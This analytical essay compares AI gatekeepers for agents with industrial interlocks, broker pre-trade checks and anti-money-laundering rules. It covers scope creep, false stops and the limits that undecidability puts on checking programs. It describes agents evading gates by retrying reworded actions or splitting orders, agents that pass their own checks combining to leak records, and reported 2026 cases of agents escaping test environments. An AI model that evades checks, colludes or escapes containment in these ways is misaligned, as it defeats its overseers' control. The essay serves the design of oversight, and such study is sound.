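Coverage shrank the most. The earlier version was a condition on the use of powerful AI in general, while the later one is a service that organisations may adopt. The test changed less. In both versions, for example, a specification can limit how much more likely harm becomes than if the AI had done nothing. On the grid, such a specification would not count a blackout that the storm would have caused anyway.

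Control is harder to settle under the new plan. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. A company that writes its own specification could write a weak one and prove that its product meets it, much as a broker could set a $5 billion credit limit for a small fund and enforce it perfectly.

ARIA has since gone further in the same direction. As of November 2026, its home page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page also invites teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system. The latest round closed to proposals on 31 October 2026. The project on containing agents is the closest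 to the original idea, but software that confines an agent to certain files and connections enforces fixed limits, as an interlock does, and doesn't have to predict the consequences of each action.

The plan changed when AI progress and politics did not go as its designers had expected. No gatekeeper was in service at the time, so these changes are not a case of a working gate gaining or losing authority.

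### Fixed rules for agents with narrow jobs

An airline's customer-service agent is a language model that can look up bookings, cancel tickets and issue refunds by calling the airline's software. It may cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken by mistake, even if its instructions forbid this. A few lines of code in the cancellation tool can check the flight's status and refuse the request, whatever the model decides.

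Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many requirements such code could enforce. They reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety and security of AI agents. A fixed check can enforce only a requirement that someone has stated. In 61 per cent of the benchmarks, the designers gave the agent no safety requirements, and in another 24 per cent they gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

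The researchers then analysed three sets of clear requirements for agents with narrow jobs. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant, a total of 93 of 126, or 74 per cent. Of those, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a command's details, insisting on a fixed format or asking the user to confirm. The other five needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

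The 74 per cent figure covers only jobs with definite written rules, so it is not a reliable estimate for AI agents in general. The medical rules also came from language models rather than a hospital. But the researchers wrote code for each requirement they counted as enforceable and checked it against the benchmark's data, so the figure is based on more than opinion.

Agents broke the enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on the test, when those rules appeared only in their instructions. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can see clearly from a refusal what went wrong, so it can try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result.

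Better models also break fewer rules. The share of customer-service runs with a violation fell from 52 per cent with GPT-4o to 20 per cent with GPT-5, and newer models may do better still. But a fixed check blocks a forbidden command from any model, so its reliability doesn't depend on which model the company uses.

The remaining requirements mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. One rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. The researchers point out that a company could make this rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That test would be definite, but it would cause a false stop when a customer asked for "money back". A second AI could judge what the customer meant, which would cause fewer false stops of this kind but would not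 guarantee that the rule was followed.

Scientific instruments need similar gates, and many already have interlocks. The Advanced Photon Source near Chicago produces intense X-rays for experiments, and its staff use AI agents to help run instruments and analyse data. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, advise treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Limits on movement, speed and exposure belong in the instrument's own controls where possible, and otherwise in ordinary code that the agent cannot alter.

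If an agent asks to move a detector too far, the controls should reject the request before it reaches the motor. The facility's existing machine-protection systems retain final authority, and a human operator can override the agent immediately. Du and colleagues also recommend a separate gateway through which agents can read selected values but change only those that their task requires. The gateway is outside the agent's software, so changing the agent's code cannot widen the agent's permissions.

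Some of the advice is meant to stop two programs from commanding the same instrument at once. Only the program that holds a lock should be able to move the instrument, and an operator can take the lock away. The lock works best close to the hardware, because a program that connects directly could otherwise bypass it. People should also confirm consequential or irreversible actions. Agents may suggest changes to shared procedures after an experiment, but the changes take effect only after experts have reviewed them, which limits the agents' authority.

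The guidance draws on one facility's experience and does not measure how many accidents the gates prevent. It also barely changes what the older gates cover. An agent is one more source of commands, and movement limits apply to it as they do to a person.

### Why no gate can judge every program

An agent that can write and run any program is much harder to check than the airline agent, which has a short list of possible actions. A result from the theory of computation limits how well any gate can check such an agent.

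No checker can examine every program and always determine correctly whether it would ever open a certain circuit breaker on the grid. If one existed, it could also determine whether any program P with no access to the breaker ever finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs P and then opens the breaker, since that program opens the breaker exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

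A gate therefore cannot block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. The proof assumes that programs may run for any length of time with unlimited memory, that the gate must check any program it is given, and that it must always reach an answer and never make either kind of error. Engineers can avoid this limit by dropping one of these conditions.

They can limit a program's time and memory. A program that may run for only an hour on a particular computer has a finite number of possible behaviours, so a checker could in principle go through them all, though this might take far too long. Or they can limit the actions available, as the airline does, so that the gate checks each command when it arrives and never has to predict what the whole program will do.

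The remaining option is to accept false stops. A gate can refuse every program without a valid proof of safety, as a strong verifier in the design by Dalrymple and colleagues would. It would never approve a program that was dangerous according to its model, but it would also refuse some safe programs because nobody had found a proof for them. The theorem does not establish whether this would happen to one safe program in ten or one in a billion, and that rate would largely determine whether keeping the gate on was practical.

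## Whether the record carries over to AI gatekeepers

Someone who hopes that AI gatekeepers will keep to their limits could argue from the older gates as follows:

1. Interlocks and pre-trade checks kept narrow powers, although the list of things they check and cover grew.
2. They kept narrow powers because they test measurable quantities, have a known safe state, belong to an owner who pays for false stops, and are many and separate.
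3. A given AI gatekeeper shares these features.

The argument from interlocks and pre-trade checks is a forecast that a particular gatekeeper's remit will stay limited, as theirs did. It could therefore hold for a system that moves laboratory motors and fail for one that reads a user's email.

### A gate that spread

The fact that safety interlocks and pre-trade checks stayed narrow is weak evidence if people chose them as examples for that reason. American banks' duties against money laundering are a useful comparison because they have had more than fifty years to expand. Private firms carry them out under government rules, as brokers do with pre-trade checks.

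The match is imperfect because most of these duties require a bank to report to the government. A report does not stop a payment, so a bank that files one is acting as a monitor. But a bank must also identify the owners of certain business customers when it opens their accounts. It also uses much of the same set of systems and procedures to obey economic sanctions, which can require it to block a transaction.

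*Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces how the anti-money-laundering system grew. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required financial institutions to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000, to help officials enforce tax and criminal law. In the 1980s the drug trade became a main target. Congress added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and enforcing sanctions has since become a major use of the same systems. The table compares the original system with the present one.

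| Question | 1970 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Keep records and report large cash transactions | Also report suspicions, check customers and enforce sanctions |
| Hazards | Tax evasion, white-collar crime and organised crime | Also drug trafficking, terrorism, corruption and sanctions evasion |
| Coverage | Mainly banks | Also money transmitters, card clubs, dealers in precious metals and cryptocurrency exchanges |
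| Test | Cash above $10,000 | The same figure, plus a judgement about what is suspicious |
| Control | The Treasury, with wide discretion from Congress | The same |

Judge and Kashyap call this history a "largely one-way ratchet". They count a sixtyfold rise in suspicious activity reports, from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, counts differently and gets higher totals. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for 2022 and 4.8 million for 2025, from about 335,000 registered institutions and other filers. Part of the rise may reflect more fraud and better detection, but Judge and Kashyap say the data cannot show how much comes from these and how much from needless reports that banks file to protect themselves.

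Evasion drove much of the growth. When people split their cash into deposits below $10,000, Congress banned the practice. Scrutiny of banks also pushed money towards other businesses, so Congress extended the duties to them in 1994. Crises drove the rest of the growth. Banks had long resisted a duty to investigate their customers, but it passed without serious opposition after the September 2001 attacks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net* adds that prosecutors now use the Act in cases where the main conduct often has nothing to do with money laundering.

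The remit can also shrink. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) reports that a rule announced in August 2026 permanently freed American companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN, though banks must still investigate their own customers. In November, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold for collecting identifying information on cross-border payments, which left the existing threshold in place (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). *AI And AML* (Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao, 2026) describes a wider, pending overhaul as the most significant in a generation.

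The claim about interlocks and pre-trade checks still holds after this comparison, but it does not extend to gates in general. The one-in-three count also cannot be used to estimate how often gates spread, because the banking example was included for having spread.

Whether a gate appears to have widened also depends on how people count gates. A refinery that extends its trip system to cover 50 more hazards records 50 new safety functions, each as narrow as the last. If engineers counted the whole trip system as one gate, that gate would cover 50 more hazards. Similarly, a historian could count each money-laundering law as a separate narrow duty and conclude that no duty had widened. The engineers' way of counting is partly justified, because every new function needs its own hazard analysis, specification and tests.

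### What kept the older gates narrow

The banking example can help to test the proposed causes, since a cause of narrowness should be missing or weaker where a gate spread.

Measurable tests seem to matter, though a fixed number does not guarantee a fixed scope. Congress has never changed the $10,000 threshold, but in 2026 it would take more than $80,000 to buy what $10,000 bought in 1970. The reports now cover transactions too small in real terms to have been reported then. Inflation widened the test, not an official or the gate's own operation. An AI gatekeeper with a limit of 100 payments a day could change in the opposite direction if its owner gave it ten times as many agents to supervise and left the limit alone.

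A measurable target may matter more than a measurable input. Engineers who need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 can stop adding protection when they reach it. Judge and Kashyap argue that money-laundering rules have no comparable baseline, because the rules' aims are too varied to define a best outcome. They cite a 2011 United Nations estimate that the system captured 0.2 per cent of illicit money flows, and anyone who wants more checks can always point to a figure that low. The Market Access Rule has no numerical target either, and its list of hazards grew more than an interlock's but less than a bank's.

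Banks have good reason to report too much. Reporting an innocent customer takes some staff time, but the law shields the bank from liability and keeps the report confidential, so the customer can hardly complain. If the bank misses a criminal, though, it may pay heavily. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases in fiscal year 2025.

Banks may also drop whole groups of customers. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Treasury Publishes Study on De-Risking* (2023) explains that the Treasury uses "de-risking" to mean ending or restricting relationships with broad categories of customers without assessing each one. The study found that compliance costs were a key factor in these decisions, according to *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023), a summary by ICBA, a trade body for community banks. A customer who loses an account this way has suffered a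 false stop that saves the bank money.

But banks also pay a great deal for the system as a whole. A survey that Judge and Kashyap cite put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. Banks' duties grew anyway, because Congress and the Treasury set them. Paying for a gate therefore restrains its growth only if whoever pays also has a say in what the gate must check. A chemical company has that say over most of its interlocks. A broker chooses its own limits but not the list of hazards its checks must cover, and the list is the part that grew.

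The cost of false stops keeps gates from spreading and also gives owners a reason to loosen the gates they have, as when Citigroup let a trader dismiss 646 warnings with one click.

The existence of a safe state is a less convincing explanation for the short list of hazards. Nuclear stations and aircraft cannot be made safe by stopping everything, yet engineers still write a separate, narrow function for each hazard. Those functions need broader powers, since a reactor's protection system must start pumps as well as stop the reaction. With a safe state, the power to refuse is enough, but the evidence here does not show that a safe state also keeps the list of hazards short.

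Keeping a safeguard separate from other systems plausibly makes it harder to repurpose, and one case supports this. Banks already had systems for monitoring payments when the government wanted to enforce sanctions against individuals, so the government could use them for that too. A pressure trip with its own sensor and valve cannot be reused in this way for a different hazard.

These causes occur together, so three cases cannot show which one mattered. Interlocks have all of them, money-laundering rules have few, and broker checks fall in between. Another possible explanation is that interlocks stayed narrow because they could not do anything else. A pressure switch cannot look for intruders, but an AI gatekeeper built on a language model might cover a new hazard after someone adds one sentence to its instructions, with no new wiring, sensor or valve.

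If the older systems have their record because they were incapable of doing more, that record will not carry over to AI gatekeepers. Owners could still deliberately make a gatekeeper's scope hard to extend. IEC 61511 already requires plants to review any change to a trip point, and a company could likewise require a hazard analysis, a test set and a named approver before its gatekeeper gets a new ground for refusal. But people would have to keep that rule, and they could relax it more easily than they could make a pressure switch respond to something other than pressure.

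### Three agents compared

How closely an AI gatekeeper resembles an interlock depends heavily on the agent it checks. The table compares three kinds of agent. Its entries are judgements about typical systems, and a particular product could differ.

| Feature | Instrument-control agent | Coding agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable test | Position, speed, exposure and rate of commands | Which files and network addresses it may use, but not whether a program is harmful | A few actions, such as the size of a payment |
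| Safe state | Usually a stopped motor and a closed shutter | Usually code left unreleased | Depends on the task |
| Who pays for a false stop | The facility, in lost instrument time | The developer or employer | The user, while the provider sets the test |
| Separate gates | Limits in the equipment, the tools and the gateway | File limits, credentials, tests and human review | Often one filter for many tasks |
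| Other routes after a refusal | Few | Many, since it can write another program | Many |

The instrument agent is the closest match. Besides limits on movement, Du and colleagues recommend restricting an agent to approved classes of commands and to a maximum rate of issuing them. They would rather give it one tool that takes an image at a chosen place than separate control of motors, shutters and detectors, which leaves a gate fewer combinations to check. They deliberately keep low-level access available for diagnosis and setup. This exception could erode the remit, because staff who find it convenient may start to use it for ordinary work. The emergency air hose at Formosa Plastics was similarly available when an operator misread the situation.

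They also advise never accepting an agent's memory of an approval in place of the authorisation record. An agent that remembers having permission to move a detector last Tuesday should still have to get permission to move it today.

The comparison with interlocks and pre-trade checks holds better for limits placed on a coding agent than for checks on the code it writes. A fixed rule can keep the agent out of a payroll database, but no checker can always tell whether a new 2,000-line program contains a harmful instruction. Holding back code is normally harmless, though the delay can do harm if the agent is repairing a hospital's failed booking system or closing a security hole that attackers are already using.

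The precedents fit general-purpose assistants worst. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent benchmarks. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent's conduct as a whole, and the five benchmarks that did state such rules were all for agents with narrow jobs. No written rule could satisfy one benchmark for customer-records software. The agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead should count as qualified in view of "recent discussions", but to answer a nearly identical question that begins "After assessing recent discussions".

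Even a narrow job can produce a long list of hazards. Hong and colleagues applied an automated version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, to the medical-records assistant and obtained 5,138 candidate requirements. Many overlapped. When the researchers had a language model merge similar requirements in a sample of 205, 77 remained. If the whole list shrank in the same proportion, it would still contain about 1,900, though merging a larger set would probably remove a larger share. A company could not build a separate interlock for each requirement, and it would be tempted to have one AI judge check them all.

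The harm from a general assistant's false stops is also distributed much as it is in banking. The provider risks bad publicity or a lawsuit if the assistant helps with something dangerous, while needless refusals waste a few minutes for each of many users. But users can switch to a competitor, which bank customers in an unpopular category often cannot do, so providers are probably under less pressure than banks to refuse too much.

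Sorting by agent is still too coarse, because one agent may need several kinds of rule. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives the example of a purchasing agent. A gate can easily enforce "buy only from approved suppliers" and "get human approval above €5,000", because the supplier and the price are known before the order goes out. Koch does not think a gate can enforce "rank suppliers fairly", which he leaves to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. His test for using a gate is whether it can observe what it needs in time, whether the rule is definite, and whether a mistake would be hard to undo.

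The price rule also needs a defence against order splitting. An agent that wants €20,000 of supplies could place five orders of €4,000, and each would pass. Bank customers split their cash deposits in the same way. The agent could do this without intending to evade the rule, because a refusal at €20,000 and an approval at €4,000 are enough to teach it that smaller orders work. Koch notes that an agent's steps may each look harmless while their combined effect is unacceptable. The purchasing gate therefore needs a running total for each supplier or purpose, like a broker's limit on orders over a short period.

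### When refusing does harm

Suppose a gatekeeper checks 1,000 medication orders a day that another AI has drafted for a hospital, and 5 of them are dangerous. It stops 99 per cent of the dangerous orders and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the 995 safe orders, about 20 a day. Suppose also that 1 in 10 dangerous orders would injure a patient, and that 1 in 50 wrongly stopped orders injures a patient through delay. All these rates are illustrative.

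The gatekeeper prevents about 0.5 injuries a day and causes about 0.4, so it is barely worth having despite the 99 per cent figure. If its false-stop rate rose above 2.5 per cent, it would injure more patients than it protected. An order-size check on a share trade can still be worthwhile at a much higher false-stop rate, because the trader can usually send a smaller order a moment later.

The hospital could send every stopped order to a pharmacist who decides within minutes. That would remove most of the harm from delay and turn the hard block into a soft one, but a busy pharmacist might approve everything. Whether this works depends on staffing, since 25 stops a day are manageable but 25 an hour on a night shift may not be.

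A different remedy is for the test to account for the risk of doing nothing. The specifications that Ammann describes can limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with inaction. A risky drug could then pass for a patient who would probably die without it, because withholding it is no safer. But the gatekeeper must then predict what would happen both with and without the drug. An interlock compares a reading with a number, while this test depends on a medical model, so changing the model changes which orders pass.

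Repeated refusals also give a gatekeeper more influence over a hospital agent, because the agent cannot leave the patient untreated. If the gatekeeper refuses nine options out of ten, the agent has to take the tenth.

### Rare demands and constant ones

A trip function that fails on 1 demand in 100 fails about once a century if the plant needs it once a year. An AI gatekeeper that misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions lets about 100 through each year if it encounters 10,000 a year. To match the trip function's one failure a century, it would have to miss no more than one dangerous action in a million.

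Ten thousand demands a year is plausible. A company whose agents take a million actions a day, or 365 million a year, would reach that number if 1 action in 36,500 were dangerous, even though about 99.997 per cent of actions would be safe.

For functions that act this often, IEC 61508 instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A hundred missed actions a year is one every 88 hours, more than a thousand times as frequent. The comparison is rough, because a stuck valve on a reactor matters more than most mistaken commands by a software agent. Still, a supplier who advertised a 1 per cent miss rate as "equivalent to SIL 2" would be applying a scale for rare events to frequent ones.

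Current filters may also miss more than 1 per cent. Koch reports that leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60 per cent of high-risk actions in WebGuard's tests of agents that use websites. He also cites ToolSafe, a step-by-step filter that cut harmful tool use under attack by 65 per cent on average. Newer models may do better.

False stops grow with volume too. A rate of 0.1 per cent on a million actions a day produces 1,000 false stops daily. In the same company about 27 actions a day are dangerous, so reviewers would see about 37 false stops for every genuine one. At three minutes each, reviewing all the stops, false and genuine, would take about 51 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people.

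If the company improves its agents until only 3 actions a day are dangerous, the false stops stay at about 1,000 and the ratio rises to more than 300 to 1. Safer agents make the gate look worse to the people who run it, and the pressure to loosen it grows just as evidence that it is useful becomes scarce. Plants have the same difficulty with a trip that has not had a real demand in twenty years, but a plant that overpressurises once a decade does not have 1,000 false trips a day.

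Many of these false stops may do little harm, because an agent can often find a permitted way to finish its task, as in the tests by Hong and colleagues. The owner of such a gate has little reason to switch it off, even if it blocks many actions. The owner has more reason to do so if a thousand stops each need a human decision.

### Agents that try again

PFD depends on the equipment and on the assumptions that demands are rare compared with proof tests and arrive independently of whether the gate is working.

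The formula PFD ≈ λT/2 relies on both assumptions because it averages over the interval between tests. If demands came every 53 minutes (10,000 a year), the next demand would expose a stuck valve, and the yearly test would add little. Accidents would start about as often as the valve stuck, once in 57 years at the failure rate of 2 per million hours used for the pressure vessel. This is why the standard switches to failures per hour.

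An AI gatekeeper's mistakes follow neither pattern. It can pass a dangerous command while every component works, and it may pass the same command again. The mistake depends on the command as well as the gatekeeper, so a test with other commands will not find it. A 1 per cent miss rate therefore describes the dangerous commands that testers tried, and is weak evidence of how the gatekeeper will handle an agent whose commands look different.

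The assumption that demands do not depend on the state of the gate fails when the gated system can learn from refusals. A closed valve does not cause overpressure to move to another pipe, but when a gatekeeper refuses a dangerous way to finish a task, an agent with a goal may try another version. If each version has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions gets through is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

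| Attempts | Chance that a dangerous version passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |

The versions are unlikely to be independent. If they resemble one another, a gate that recognises the first may recognise them all, and the table overstates the risk. If the agent learns from each refusal what the gate looks for, the table understates the risk. The larger effect depends on the agent and the gate, and a test with unrelated commands would not show which it is.

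A gate can limit the attempts by staying closed after a refusal until a person resets it, as a pressure trip does. If it shut the agent down at the third refusal, the chance that a dangerous version passed would be about 3 per cent. But false stops would also halt some harmless tasks. At the 0.1 per cent rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions to finish a task would meet one false stop on average, and about 8 per cent of harmless tasks would be halted. Raising the limit to five refusals would cut that to about 0.4 per cent, but would raise the chance that a dangerous version passed to about 5 per cent.

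An agent cannot get past a fixed check like the airline's by retrying, because rewording a request doesn't change whether the flight has departed. Retrying helps an agent evade a gate only when the gate's test imperfectly matches the real hazard, as when it allows any order below €5,000 instead of checking whether a manager would approve the purchase.

Evasion is a practical concern for AI gatekeepers. During 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Engineers who design a pressure trip do not have to plan for gas that deliberately evades it. Money launderers, however, did try to evade the checks on them. Each time officials closed one route, another became more attractive, and Congress kept extending the rules.

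### What others take from the older industries

Writers who compare AI oversight with established safety practice disagree more about how widely the older methods apply than about their value. Koch draws on NASA's software requirements and on Assured Autonomy, an American defence research programme. In both, checks during operation are one part of a process that also includes design, documentation, independent review and monitoring. He concludes that organisations should not try to convert a whole governance standard into run-time rules. In his view, filtering alone usually cannot make a badly scoped agent with wide access safe.

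Koch's paper proposes a design method that he says still needs testing, and its only case is invented. The HSE study of control-system incidents gives the method some indirect support, since most of the main causes arose before the systems entered service. But Koch's argument covers only where to place a control, and a well-placed control could still acquire new duties later.

The committees that write functional safety standards accept the comparison in part, since the draft of IEC 61508 leaves out AI software for which nobody knows adequate methods. That excludes many of the systems that advocates of AI gatekeepers most want to control. A buyer can learn from the draft when an interlock-style guarantee is unavailable, but will find little help with what to use instead.

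Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, are more pessimistic. They argue that filters, predictors and certificates can give only imperfect protection against an agent that can run arbitrary programs. They also prove that agents that are safe separately can behave unsafely together, so many small gates may not be able to replace one large one. Suppose one agent may read customer records but not send email, while another may send email but not read the records. Each passes its own check, but if they can exchange messages, the records can leave the company.

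Interlocks face a milder version of this problem when two vessels vent to the same flare. Engineers handle it by listing the dangerous combinations in advance, which is feasible for a few dozen vessels with fixed pipes. Such a list is much harder to make for agents that can open a new channel to each other by writing a file. The proof covers the worst case, not how often ordinary agents are unsafe in combination. It is a reason to keep separate gates and also check the channels that agents share.

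Judge and Kashyap, writing about bank regulation, propose that officials who add a duty should first ask whether it will make the system harder to change later, and whether a new system would work better than another patch on the old one. They also want periodic reviews of the whole system by people less involved in running it. A company could apply both ideas to an AI gatekeeper. Before adding fraud detection to a gate built to protect patient records, for instance, it would have to consider building a second gate, and each year someone outside the team would review everything the first gate now refuses.
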